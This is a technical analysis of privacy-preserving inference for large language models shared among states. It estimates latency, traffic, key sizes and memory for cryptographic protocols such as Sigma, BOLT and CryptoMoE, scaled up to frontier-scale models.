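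*MPCache* needs no retraining, so states could use it on a model they have already split. All parties know how many tokens it drops, but they can fix this number in advance for a given text length, so the number need not depend on the content.

### Drafting with a public model

Decoding is slow mainly because each pass produces only one token. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pass over several tokens takes little longer than a pass over one. With FLAN-T5-XL, which has 3 billion weights, a pass took 1.2 times as long for 8 tokens and 1.5 times as long for 16. This is because the number of rounds stays the same and several tokens make better use of the slots in each ciphertext.

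Speculative sampling lets the parties check several guessed tokens at once. The user drafts the next few tokens by running a small public model in plaintext. The parties then run the private model on all the drafts in one pass, which gives its probabilities at every position. If the public model gave a token probability $q$ and the private model gives it $p$, the user keeps it with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. For example, a draft with $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.4$ is kept 80 percent of the time. At the first rejection, the user discards the remaining drafts and draws a replacement from the positive part of the difference between the two distributions, so each pass yields at least one token. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text from the private model alone.

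Computing $p/q$ on shares would require a division. Li and colleagues avoid it by having the user multiply $q$ by a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and testing whether $rq$ exceeds $p$. They also fetch the one relevant score for each draft before comparing, instead of comparing all 32,000. For four drafts with Vicuna-7B, this cut the acceptance step from 14.8 to 1.2 seconds. A single layer of the model took 7.1 seconds.

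The speedup depends on how often the private model accepts a draft. If it accepts each one independently with probability $\alpha$, a pass with $\gamma$ drafts yields on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and eight drafts, that is 4.3 tokens in 1.2 times the time, or a speedup of 3.6. Li and colleagues measured acceptance rates between 52 and 84 percent after training the public models to imitate the private ones, and report speedups from 2.1 to 6.0. The upper end looks optimistic, since the formula gives only about 4 for an acceptance rate of 84 percent. They estimate the saving in passes as $1/(1-\alpha)$, which assumes drafts of unlimited length.

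Drafting saves time but doesn't reduce traffic, because the parties send data to compute the nonlinear functions for every drafted token, including those that the private model rejects. In the example, the parties process about nine tokens to get 4.3. If they use function secret sharing with reusable weight masks, they also use up about twice as many keys per token of the answer. The time saved depends on the system, and would be smaller in *PUMA*, where a LLaMA-7B pass over eight tokens took 1.6 times as long as a pass over four.

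The user must be able to read both the prompt and the answer as it appears. This is normally the case, but it means the prompt can't be kept secret from the person who runs the public model. The user also learns which drafts failed and sees the private model's full distribution at the first failure. Li and colleagues count this as no extra disclosure because they assume the user sees the distributions anyway, but it discloses more about the model than returning only the chosen tokens would.

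Training the public model took about a million tokens of the private model's output. Generating these one at a time after the model is split, at *PUMA*'s 164 seconds per token, would take five years, so states should also generate them before the split. Alternatively, they could publish a smaller model from the same family. Small FLAN-T5 models reached acceptance rates of 54 to 82 percent with FLAN-T5-XL even without further training. But a public model that imitates the private one well also makes some of the private model's abilities public.

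### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward network consists of many smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the best few. If $K$ is the set of chosen experts and $g_i$ the weight that the router gives to expert $E_i$, the output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in K} g_i\,E_i(x).$$

DeepSeekMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has 16.4 billion weights but uses only 2.8 billion of them for any one token. LLaMA-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 also use this design.

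When a mixture-of-experts model runs on secret shares, the choice of experts has to stay secret because it depends on the text. *CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one layer of DeepSeekMoE, mathematical questions activated experts 3 and 60 especially often, while other reasoning questions used the experts evenly. A party that saw the choices, or even the number of tokens per expert, could therefore infer something about the subject of the text.

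The parties can hide which experts the model chooses by running every expert on every token and multiplying the unwanted outputs by a secret-shared zero. For QWenMoE, which chooses 4 of 60 experts, this takes 15 times as much expert computation. The model then requires roughly as much work as a dense model with the same total number of weights, so the mixture-of-experts design loses its main advantage.

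#### Giving every expert the same number of tokens

Zhou and colleagues instead give each expert a fixed number of tokens, set at twice the average an expert receives. The parties add dummy tokens if an expert receives too few, and drop the tokens with the lowest router scores if it receives too many. With 1,000 tokens each routed to 6 of 64 experts, the average is 94, so each expert processes 188. Together, the experts process about 12,000 tokens, compared with 6,000 in plaintext and 64,000 if every expert processes every token.

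To fill an expert's places, the parties securely test which tokens the router assigned to it, rank them by score and fetch the top ones without learning their positions. The table gives the traffic per token and the average time per prompt token on a 3-gigabit-per-second connection. "Visible routing" means the parties know which experts each token uses.

| Model | Every expert | Fixed number per expert | Visible routing | Accuracy, fixed number | Accuracy, visible routing |
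|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.33 min, 9.2 GB | 0.76 min, 2.5 GB | 0.83 min, 1.3 GB | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| OLMoE | 0.99 min, 3.8 GB | 0.36 min, 1.3 GB | 0.34 min, 0.6 GB | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| QWenMoE | 1.98 min, 7.6 GB | 0.56 min, 1.8 GB | 0.64 min, 1.1 GB | 62.0% | 62.0% |

These averages come from batches of about 1,000 tokens, so one batch takes DeepSeekMoE almost 13 hours. For two of the models, hiding the routing appears to add no time only because the secure version packs ciphertexts more efficiently, which requires equal numbers of tokens. For DeepSeekMoE, fixing the number of tokens reduced the time from 2.33 to 1.20 minutes, and the packing reduced it further. A system that multiplies shares instead of ciphertexts should get only the first gain, about a factor of two.

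The method works poorly for texts under 64 tokens, because the tokens then spread too unevenly over the experts. It does not help a single user during decoding, because each pass has only one new token and every expert must process at least one to hide the choice, so all of them run. The parties would need to decode dozens or hundreds of conversations together for it to help. Ranking the tokens also takes many rounds of communication, which is slow over long distances. Zhou and colleagues checked the accuracy of their routing on LLaMA-4 Scout, which has 109 billion weights, but their machine did not have enough memory to run the encrypted version.

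*CipherGenome* (2026) also uses padding to hide the routing, in a genome model with 15.1 billion weights. The padding reduces an observer's ability to infer the routing to near chance. However, the weights are public, so the system protects only the input.

#### Selecting the expert's weights in secret

*SecMoE* has the parties multiply each expert's weights by a secret number, 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. Adding the results gives an encrypted copy of the chosen expert, and the parties run only that copy. For a small model with 128 experts and an eight-token input, this took 2.5 minutes and 0.82 gigabytes of traffic, compared with 9.8 minutes and 5.8 gigabytes when BumbleBee ran every expert. The traffic barely changed between 16 and 128 experts. These tests used one expert per token, whereas the models in the table use several.

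The server in *SecMoE* can read the weights, so it can combine the experts on its own once it has the encrypted choice. States with secret-shared weights would have to communicate to combine them. With replicated secret sharing, each party would have to send one number for every weight in the combined expert. An expert in Switch-Base, the larger model in the tests, has 4.7 million weights, so each party would send 38 megabytes per token in every mixture-of-experts layer. Multiplying every expert's weights by a 1 or 0 also takes as many local multiplications as running every expert on one token, so the parties would avoid only some of the work for activation functions and truncation.

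Fixing the number of tokens per expert is more useful to such states, because the parties select tokens rather than weights, and that step works the same whoever can read the weights. For a single conversation, though, the parties would still have to run every expert during decoding.

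## Allowing for distance between the parties

Dropping tokens or experts saves arithmetic and traffic, but the parties still have to exchange messages many times in every layer. On a local network, a message arrives within a fraction of a millisecond. Between continents, it can take a tenth of a second. States that share a model would probably want to keep their machines at home, so they need a way to convert local run times into long-distance ones. The rough formula for the online time is accurate enough for this, with the traffic halved because a connection can carry data both ways at once:

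$$T \approx C + \frac{B}{2W} + R\cdot\mathrm{RTT}.$$

As before, $C$ is the time for local computation and $R$ is the number of rounds. $B$ is now the total traffic from both parties, and $W$ is the bandwidth in each direction. The last term counts a full round trip (RTT) for every round, so it is too high when both parties send at the same time.

### Testing the formula on BOLT

Pang and colleagues ran *BOLT* on BERT-base over five connections, simulated by slowing the link between two cloud machines. Without word elimination, the two parties send 59.6 gigabytes in 10,509 rounds. On the local network, with 3 gigabits per second and a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, the run took 185 seconds. By the formula, sending takes 79 of those seconds and waiting takes 8, which leaves 97 for computation. The other four connections test the formula. All times are in seconds.

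| Bandwidth, round trip | Computation | Sending | Waiting | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Mbps, 40 ms | 97 | 1,192 | 420 | 1,710 | 1,563 | +9% |
| 200 Mbps, 80 ms | 97 | 1,192 | 841 | 2,130 | 1,949 | +9% |
| 100 Mbps, 40 ms | 97 | 2,384 | 420 | 2,902 | 2,855 | +2% |
| 100 Mbps, 80 ms | 97 | 2,384 | 841 | 3,322 | 3,139 | +6% |

Without halving the traffic, the formula would predict times 66 to 82 percent too high. The formula also works for the two other systems in the same tests. Its predictions are within 7 percent of the measured times for Iron, which sends 281 gigabytes in 13,663 rounds, and within 13 percent for *BOLT* with word elimination.

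The formula overestimates the waiting time. Doubling the round-trip time should add 420 seconds according to the formula, but it added 386 at 200 megabits per second and 284 at 100. Some of the waiting probably overlaps with sending, since a party can start on the next message while a large one is still in transit.

Distance slows layer normalization the most. It took 14 seconds on the local network and 653 seconds at 200 megabits per second with an 80-millisecond round trip, more than softmax (434) or GELU (416). Raising the round trip from 40 to 80 milliseconds added 223 seconds to normalization but only 52 to softmax and 27 to GELU. Those 223 seconds correspond to about 5,600 rounds, twice the total implied by the 220 per layer that Pang and colleagues list. Their count therefore probably covers only one of the two normalizations in each layer. If so, the second one also accounts for 7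 of the 17 gigabytes missing from their traffic breakdown.

### A test between continents

*Federated Inference* (2026), a study of organizations that pool their models, measured run times for *CrypTen* with three parties on small cloud machines over real long-distance connections. The models were LeNet and ResNet-18, image classifiers much smaller than a language model, so the times themselves do not carry over to transformers, though the way they grow with distance does.

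| Location of the parties | Round trip | Bandwidth | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One zone in Stockholm | 0.2 ms | 4.9 Gbps | 0.31 s | 6.2 s |
| Different zones in Stockholm | 1.2 ms | 4.9 Gbps | 0.59 s | 7.1 s |
| London, Paris, Stockholm | 6–32 ms | 0.9–2.7 Gbps | 9.1 s | 44 s |
| Seoul, Stockholm | 250 ms | 120 Mbps | 73 s | 310 s |
| South Africa, Sweden, South Korea | 170–295 ms | 95–180 Mbps | 84 s | 366 s |

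The two Stockholm rows have the same bandwidth, so the difference between them comes from waiting for messages, and it equals about 290 round trips for LeNet and 990 for ResNet-18. In the three long-distance rows, the added time is 276 to 289 times the longest round trip for LeNet and 1,179 to 1,220 times for ResNet-18. Waiting therefore explains nearly all of the slowdown for LeNet and about four fifths of it for ResNet-18. The added time also tracks the longest round trip, which suggests that the most distant pair limits the speed of the whole group and that one remote party would slow every inference even if the others were close together.

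Bandwidth also fell with distance, from 4.9 gigabits per second to about 120 megabits. A sender can have only a limited amount of unconfirmed data in transit, and confirmations take longer to return from farther away. The amount in transit was 3.75 megabytes between Seoul and Stockholm (120 megabits per second over 250 milliseconds) and 3.6 megabytes in Europe (0.9 gigabits per second over 32 milliseconds). Such similar amounts suggest that the cause was probably a limit in the software settings rather than the cables. Larger buffers or several parallel connections would lift that limit.

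### Rounds per layer in Sigma

*Sigma* does not report the number of rounds, but we can use the formula to infer it from Gupta and colleagues' runs at 305 megabits per second and 60 milliseconds, where Llama2-7B took 5.7 minutes instead of 23 seconds. Subtracting the time for computation and sending from the measured time leaves the time spent waiting, and dividing that by 60 milliseconds gives the number of round trips.

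| Model | Layers | Measured | Computation | Sending | Waiting | Inferred round trips per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 55 s | 1 s | 13 s | 41 s | 57 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 53 s | 1 s | 11 s | 41 s | 57 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 122 s | 3 s | 35 s | 84 s | 59 |
| GPT-Neo | 24 | 150 s | 5 s | 53 s | 92 s | 64 |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | 343 s | 18 s | 158 s | 167 s | 87 |
| Llama2-13B | 40 | 500 s | 30 s | 248 s | 223 s | 93 |

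The number should depend on a layer's structure and hardly at all on its width, so the rise from 57 to 93 is suspicious. The models with the highest values also send the most data, which suggests that sending took longer than the formula assumes. If the connection reached only 80 percent of its stated bandwidth, the values would range only from 52 to 67.

The protocol descriptions support the lower values. The steps that Gupta and colleagues list add up to about 102 message exchanges for a BERT layer with 128 tokens: 30 for softmax, 36 for the two normalizations, 6 for GELU, and 30 for six successive matrix products and their truncations. Ma and colleagues counted the exchanges when they ran *Sigma*, and their projected times imply 94 per layer. Both parties send at the same time, so each exchange takes half a round trip. That makes 47 to 51 round trips per layer, close to the 57 inferred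 for BERT-base.

These results also help settle whether *Sigma*'s published traffic figures cover one party or both. If the 18.9 gigabytes for Llama2-13B were the traffic of one party, sending them would take 496 of the 500 seconds, leaving 4 seconds for all the computation and waiting. But the whole run took 38 seconds on a local network. The figures must therefore cover both parties, perhaps because each party counts what it receives as well as what it sends. The total for Llama2-7B is then 12 gigabytes, not 24. The formula that Ma and colleagues use, which doubles the traffic and counts a full round trip for every exchange, would give about 120 seconds for BERT-base on this connection, more than twice the measured time.

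The lower traffic also changes the nonlinear functions' share of the running time. The earlier limit of 37 percent for Llama2-7B on this connection assumed that all 12 gigabytes go in one direction. With half of the data going each way, sending takes less time, so waiting makes up more of the total. The nonlinear functions cause about 70 percent of the exchanges, so their share could be close to half.

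For *CrypTen* on BERT-base, the same calculation gives about 640 round trips per layer, 11 times as many as for *Sigma*. *CrypTen* took 9.9 minutes on this connection, almost 8 of them spent waiting. *Sigma*'s advantage at this distance therefore comes mostly from needing fewer round trips.

The long-distance times for *Sigma* assume that both parties already have their keys. At 305 megabits per second, a dealer would need 1.9 hours to send one party the 255 gigabytes of keys for a single pass of Llama2-7B. Key delivery involves no back-and-forth, so its speed depends only on bandwidth. States could also transport the keys on disks.

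### Round-trip times between distant sites

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so every 1,000 kilometres between two parties adds at least 10 milliseconds to the round trip. Cable detours and network equipment add more delay. The table compares this minimum with median round-trip times between cloud data centres in June 2025, from Microsoft's *azure network latency*. The last column gives the waiting time for one pass of Llama2-7B in *Sigma*, assuming 57 to 87 round trips per layer.

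| Sites | Minimum in straight fibre | Measured round trip | Waiting per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| London–Paris | 3 ms | 11 ms | 0.3–0.5 min |
| Virginia–London | 60 ms | 79 ms | 2.4–3.7 min |
| London–Pune | 75 ms | 137 ms | 4.2–6.4 min |
| Virginia–Tokyo | 110 ms | 165 ms | 5.0–7.7 min |
| Virginia–Hong Kong | 130 ms | 215 ms | 6.5–10.0 min |
| London–Tokyo | 95 ms | 230 ms | 7.0–10.7 min |
| Virginia–Pune | 130 ms | 241 ms | 7.3–11.2 min |

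Between Virginia and London, each generated token would therefore take at least two minutes, even with unlimited bandwidth and instant computation. A more direct cable could shorten the round trip between London and Tokyo by more than half, but the round trip between Virginia and London is already at most a third longer than the minimum.

### Which remedies shorten the wait

| Remedy | Computation | Sending | Waiting |
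|---|---|---|---|
| Faster processors | Less | Same | Same |
| More bandwidth | Same | Less | Same |
| Dropping tokens | Less | Less | Same or slightly more |
| Batching, per query | Same or less | Same | Less |
| Drafting with a public model, per generated token | More | More | Less |
| Protocols or functions with fewer rounds | Varies | Varies | Less |
| Moving the parties closer together | Same | Often less | Less |

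More bandwidth helps little once waiting on round trips takes up most of the time. For Llama2-7B in *Sigma* with a 60-millisecond round trip, sending and waiting take equally long at about 290 megabits per second. Increasing the bandwidth about 30-fold, from 305 megabits to 9.4 gigabits per second, would reduce the total time only from 343 to 190 seconds.

Reducing the traffic also helps less as the parties get farther apart. Word elimination in *BOLT* cuts the traffic by more than half, but sorting the words increases the number of rounds from 10,509 to 10,901. The change made inference 2.1 times faster at 100 megabits per second and 40 milliseconds, where sending data takes most of the time, but only 1.4 times faster at 200 megabits per second and 80 milliseconds. *FuseFSS* has almost the same number of rounds as *Sigma*, about 93 per layer, so its advantage also shrinks with distance.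 Ma and colleagues project that its speedup on BERT-base would fall from 1.40 to 1.12 with a 4-millisecond round trip.

Batching spreads the network delay over many queries. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a two-server system that predicts how drugs interact with proteins. In each round, a server sends one message with the masked values of every sample in the batch, so the whole batch needs 37 rounds. With a 100-millisecond round trip, 37 rounds would take 3.7 seconds, or about 0.06 seconds per sample in a batch of 64. But each sample still needs its own traffic and preprocessed material.

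Batching helps a transformer more when more of its time goes into waiting. On the 305-megabit connection, a batch of 64 would reduce the time per query in *Sigma* from 55 to about 15 seconds for BERT-base, but only from 343 to about 179 seconds for Llama2-7B. The Llama2-7B batch would take more than three hours, and no user would get an answer until it finished. Batching therefore suits states with many questions to process overnight, but it does not make a conversation faster.

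Drafting with a public model also saves rounds of communication. Li and colleagues measured how the time for a layer changes with the number of tokens under four combinations of bandwidth and delay. The time rose most noticeably on the best network, where waiting makes up less of the total. Drafting should therefore save proportionally more time when the parties are far apart, provided that the connection has enough bandwidth for the rejected drafts.

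Moving the machines closer together is the only remedy that shortens every round. The states could install their machines in the same neutral country, or even in the same building, where the machines would communicate almost as fast as on a local network. The states would have to trust the host not to seize the machines and the shares on them. Using sites in two neighbouring countries would be a compromise that lets each state keep its share on its own territory. With a round trip of about 11 milliseconds, as between London and Paris, the waiting time for Llama2-7B falls to 20 to 30 seconds per pass.

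## Estimating the cost for a frontier-scale model split among states

The largest model in the published measurements has 13 billion weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions or trillions. Frontier laboratories do not publish their architectures, so an estimate has to use large open models. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, meaning it uses all 405 billion weights for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions as 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 53,248 activations per token in each feed-forward network. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion weights.

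### Scaling constants from Sigma

*Sigma*'s traffic depends on activations rather than weights, so it should grow with the number of tokens, layers and entries per vector. We can test this by dividing the totals that Gupta and colleagues measured for 128 tokens by the product of these three numbers.

| Model | Layers | Width | Traffic | Traffic per token, layer and unit of width | Keys per party | Keys per token, layer and unit of width |
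|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 0.82 GB | 0.70 kB | 14.3 GB | 12.1 kB |
| GPT-Neo | 24 | 2,048 | 4.03 GB | 0.64 kB | 76.2 GB | 12.1 kB |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 12.07 GB | 0.72 kB | 255.4 GB | 15.2 kB |
| Llama2-13B | 40 | 5,120 | 18.90 GB | 0.72 kB | 419.0 GB | 16.0 kB |

For both Llama2 models, traffic per token is about 0.72 kilobytes for each layer and unit of width, and the two figures differ by no more than half a percent. Llama 3.1 405B is ten times as large as Llama2-13B when measured by layers multiplied by width, but its layers have a similar shape. For each unit of width, a layer produces 9.6 numbers that need truncation and evaluates 3.3 activation functions, compared with 10.4 and 2.7 in Llama2-7B. Each attention head covers 128 entries in all three models. Multiplying 0.72 kilobytes by 126 layers and a width of 16,384 gives about 1.5 gigabytes of traffic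 per token for Llama 3.1 405B.

The same calculation gives 31 to 33 gigabytes of keys per token for each party. However, the key figures rise slightly from the 7B to the 13B model because they include masks for the weights, which grow with the square of the width. The keys that Ma and colleagues measured for *Sigma* on LLaMA-7B with 16, 32 and 64 tokens, together with the 255.4 gigabytes for 128 tokens, fit the formula

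$$\text{keys in GB} \approx 48.2 + 1.44\,n + 0.0014\,n^2$$

for a text of $n$ tokens. It reproduces all four sizes to within 0.1 gigabytes. The fixed part is again probably the weight masks. Subtracting it, at seven bytes per weight, from both Llama2 totals leaves 12.4 kilobytes per token, layer and unit of width for each model.

At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B needs 26 gigabytes of keys per token for each party, plus 2.9 terabytes of weight masks. The dealer delivers the masks only once if the parties can reuse them; otherwise it sends 2.9 terabytes to each party for every generated token, which takes almost four minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Reuse is therefore one of the most important assumptions in the estimate, and it requires a dealer that keeps the masks.

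### The estimate for one token

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two semi-honest states and a dealer | *Sigma*'s setting |
| Traffic | 0.72 kB per token, layer and unit of width | Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B |
| Keys per party | 12.4 kB per token, layer and unit of width | The same models, with reusable weight masks |
| Round trips | 57 to 87 per layer | *Sigma*'s long-distance runs |
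| Round-trip time | 100 ms between capitals, 0.05 ms in one building | Typical of an intercontinental link, and *Sigma*'s local network |
| Memory per party | 16 bytes per weight | A 64-bit masked weight and a 64-bit share of its mask |
| Text length | About 128 tokens | The length in *Sigma*'s main tests |

Applying these values to the three sizes of Llama 3 gives the following figures for each generated token.

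| Model | Traffic | Keys per party | Round trips | Waiting between capitals | Waiting in one building | Memory per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.09 GB | 1.6 GB | 1,800–2,800 | 3–5 min | 0.1 s | 0.13 TB |
| 70B | 0.47 GB | 8.1 GB | 4,600–7,000 | 8–12 min | 0.2–0.3 s | 1.1 TB |
| 405B | 1.5 GB | 26 GB | 7,200–11,000 | 12–18 min | 0.4–0.5 s | 6.5 TB |

Network latency accounts for nearly all the time it takes to run the 405B model between capitals. Sending 1.5 gigabytes, half in each direction, takes only 0.6 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, so more bandwidth would not noticeably speed up a single conversation.

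Inference with the 405B model probably takes about 10,000 round trips per token, or 17 minutes at 100 milliseconds each. *Sigma*'s protocols suggest a figure near the lower end of the range, but the count per layer leaves out the rounds needed to choose the next token from the vocabulary. Lengthening the text from 128 to 10,000 tokens also adds about 900 round trips per token, because finding the largest attention score takes 14 levels of comparisons instead of 7.

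The 405B model may also need more than the 48 bits per number that *Sigma* used for both Llama2 models. Its longest sums have 53,248 terms, almost five times as many as in Llama2-7B, so they could need two or three more bits, which would raise the traffic by about 5 percent. No one has published accuracy tests of fixed-point inference on shares for a model of this size.

### Memory and local computation

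The ordinary model takes 405 gigabytes when stored with 8 bits per weight. A single 64-bit share of every weight takes eight times as much, or 3.2 terabytes. Beaver multiplication and three-party replicated sharing each double this to 6.5 terabytes per party.

If a GPU has 200 gigabytes of memory, each state needs at least 33 GPUs just for the weights, compared with three for the ordinary model. The parties also need room for keys. According to *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction*, preprocessed material has to be in GPU memory during the online phase. The 26 gigabytes of keys for one token of a short text would fit easily if split across the GPUs.

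Local computation is harder to estimate than traffic. *Sigma* spent about 18 seconds of its 23-second run of Llama2-7B on computing and copying keys. Scaling that up by layers and width gives about 2 seconds per token for the 405B model on one GPU. The 33 GPUs could share this work, but because tokens are generated one at a time, they have to read all 6.5 terabytes of weight material for every token, whereas *Sigma* read its weights once for 128 tokens. This reading takes a fraction of a second if all the GPUs read their parts at the same time, but several seconds on GPUs as slow as *Sigma*'s if they hold different layers and work one after another.

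With all the machines in one building, each token of a short text should therefore take one to several seconds. For comparison, Moonshot AI's ordinary service outputs 62 tokens per second, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

### A 10,000-token answer

Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so 10,000 tokens is a realistic length for a response to a difficult question. At 17 minutes per token, the 405B model run between capitals would take 116 days to generate that response. The ordinary Kimi K3 service generates the same number of tokens in less than three minutes.

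Multiplying the traffic and keys for one token by 10,000 would give too low a total, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Scaling up the linear and quadratic parts of *Sigma*'s figures separately gives these totals for the whole answer:

| | Work that is the same for every token | Attention to earlier tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, both parties | 14 TB | 87 TB | 100 TB |
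| Keys per party | 230 TB | 2,200 TB | 2,400 TB |

The attention figures are the least certain part of the estimate, because they extend measurements on texts of up to 128 tokens to texts almost 80 times as long. Quadratic growth is a reasonable assumption, since the parties do the same work for every attention score and *Sigma*'s traffic for GPT-2 grew quadratically up to 1,024 tokens. But a small error in the quadratic term for short texts becomes large at 10,000 tokens.

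In one building, waiting for messages would take 1.4 hours over the 10,000 passes. Sending 100 terabytes, half in each direction, would add 1.1 hours at 100 gigabits per second. Copying keys to the GPUs and computing with them would take about 1.5 hours if 33 GPUs shared the work evenly. Producing the answer would then take about four hours, or perhaps ten if the work were divided poorly among the GPUs.

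Those four to ten hours don't include delivering the keys. Over a 100-gigabit connection, a dealer would need 54 hours to deliver 2.4 petabytes of keys to one party. With the parties in one building, delivering the keys would therefore take longer than the computation. At a cloud price of 5 cents per gigabyte, delivering the keys for one answer to both parties would cost about $240,000. States with their own cables would avoid this charge but would have to store petabytes of keys or generate them as the parties use them.

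If the parties dropped old tokens from the attention cache and kept only a tenth of it, the keys could shrink to about 450 terabytes per party, which a dealer could deliver in 10 hours. But the parties would need additional keys to select the tokens, and the model could lose details from its earlier reasoning. *MPCache* presents a method for selecting tokens, but the published results cover only protocols without function secret sharing, so the method's effect on key size is unknown.

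### Serving many users in batches

The parties can generate the next token for many conversations in the same rounds. Between capitals, a pass takes about 1,000 seconds for one short conversation and would take only about 60 seconds longer for 100, given a 10-gigabit connection. Each user would still wait 17 minutes or more for every token, but the system would produce far more text overall.

The supply of keys limits how many questions the states can process. With a 100-gigabit connection to each party, a dealer can deliver about 1.1 petabytes of keys per party per day. A question with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer uses about 45 terabytes, so the states could process 24 such questions a day. If the parties were in different capitals, each answer would take almost six days, and the states would have to run about 140 conversations at the same time to use all the keys. If the parties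 were in one building, the limit would still be 24 questions a day, but the answers could arrive within minutes to hours.

A batch of 140 such conversations would also need about 8 terabytes of keys for each pass, more than the 6.5 terabytes of weight material. The parties would have to move the keys into GPU memory one layer at a time, or buy more GPUs.

The limit rises in proportion to the speed of key delivery, so ten connections of 100 gigabits per second would allow 240 questions a day. A commercial service that answers millions of questions a day would need tens of thousands of times that capacity, even if every question were this short.

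### A mixture-of-experts model

Kimi K3 has more weights than Llama 3.1 405B but uses fewer of them for each token, about 104 billion. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, a width of 7,168 and 896 experts per layer. The model selects 16 of these experts for each token and always uses two additional shared experts. Moonshot AI released the weights in July 2026 and those of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* places the main change in attention in 24 of the layers, so the estimate for K3 should be a reasonable guide to its successor.

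In plaintext, K3 requires about a quarter as much matrix arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 405B. If the parties hide the routing by running every expert, each with 3,072 activations, each mixture-of-experts layer has 2.8 million activations per token. The whole model then has 38 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. If traffic and keys grow in proportion, each token needs about 55 gigabytes of traffic and almost 1 terabyte of keys per party. These figures are slightly too high, since attention and normalization don't grow with the number of experts. Even so, delivering the keys for one token over a 100-gigabit connection would take more than a minute.

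*CryptoMoE*'s fixed number of tokens per expert would reduce this to about 2 gigabytes of traffic and 37 gigabytes of keys per token, but only for large batches. To match the average of 94 tokens per expert in the *CryptoMoE* tests, K3 would need a batch of about 5,300 tokens. During decoding, that would require 5,300 simultaneous conversations, and delivering their keys at 100 gigabits per second would take more than four hours for each new token.

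The waiting time would be slightly shorter because K3 has 93 layers instead of 126. With the same number of round trips per layer, it would be about 12 minutes between capitals. Selecting 16 of 896 experts on secret shares in almost every layer would add to this.

K3 could also handle long texts more efficiently. In 69 of its 93 layers, it replaces ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. Only the other 24 layers, with 96 heads each, compute scores for every earlier token, so K3 computes a seventh as many scores as the 405B model. This saving remains theoretical because none of the systems measured so far has a protocol for Kimi Delta Attention or for K3's activation function.

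Memory would be a greater burden. At 16 bytes per weight, each party needs 45 terabytes to hold K3, or about 225 GPUs with 200 gigabytes each. Hiding the routing also removes much of a mixture-of-experts model's saving in computation, so states that want to share a model should prefer a dense one, even if it costs more to run in plaintext than a mixture-of-experts model of similar ability.

### Which way the estimate errs

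The estimate is probably too low for the security that rival states would want. It assumes that two states follow the protocol and both trust a dealer. Scaling Mosformer's preprocessing for BERT-base by layers and width gives a rough estimate of the overhead without a dealer. Preprocessing for one token of the 405B model would take 9 minutes and 71 gigabytes on ordinary processors and a 1-gigabit network. With malicious security, it would take 16 minutes and 118 gigabytes. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but even in one building, preprocessing could take much longer than the online phase.

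More states would raise the overhead further. *Federated Inference* reports that going from two to five parties in *CrypTen* raised the time to run small neural networks from less than a second to several seconds, even without network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes tests of protocols for larger groups, with 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties, including some on a simulated network with a 40-millisecond round trip and 100 megabits per second. None of these tests covers a transformer.

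Better protocols would lower the estimate. *FuseFSS* has smaller keys than *Sigma*, and Ma and colleagues report that generating them for BERT and GPT models also takes 14 to 23 percent less time. These savings are useful when the machines are in one building, where keys are the bottleneck, but hardly matter when the machines are in different capitals.

Fewer rounds would make a larger difference. If a protocol needed 10 round trips between capitals per layer, the 405B model would take about two minutes to generate each token. With one round trip per layer, each token would still take 12.6 seconds, and a 10,000-token answer would take 35 hours.

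Drafting with a public model could also reduce the time. If each pass yielded 4.3 tokens, as in the earlier example, the 116 days would fall to about 27, although the parties would use about twice as many keys. Combining drafting with a protocol that needs 10 round trips per layer would cut the time to about three and a half days. No published system combines the two at this scale.

### Choosing a site, a model and a way of using it

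The table compares the waiting time for a 10,000-token answer under several arrangements. It assumes about 80 round trips per layer and leaves out the delivery of keys.

| Arrangement | Waiting per token | Waiting for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 405B model, distant capitals (100 ms) | 17 min | 116 days |
| 70B model, distant capitals | 11 min | 73 days |
| 8B model, distant capitals | 4 min | 29 days |
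| 405B model, neighbouring countries (11 ms) | 1.8 min | 13 days |
| 405B model, one building (0.05 ms) | 0.5 s | 1.4 hours |

A smaller model shortens the wait surprisingly little, because the number of rounds depends on the number of layers, and the 8B model has a fiftieth of the weights but a quarter of the layers. It reduces the keys and memory needed much more. The 8B model would need about 150 terabytes of keys per party for the same answer, which a 100-gigabit connection could deliver in three and a half hours. If states could commission a model for this purpose, they should make it wide, with as few layers as they can without making it less capable.

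Moving the machines closer together is far more effective. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a mutually verified data centre that can run privacy-preserving computations. The centre is meant for checking compliance with AI agreements, but states could also use such a site to run a shared model. Each state would install its own machine there, and short cables would connect the machines.

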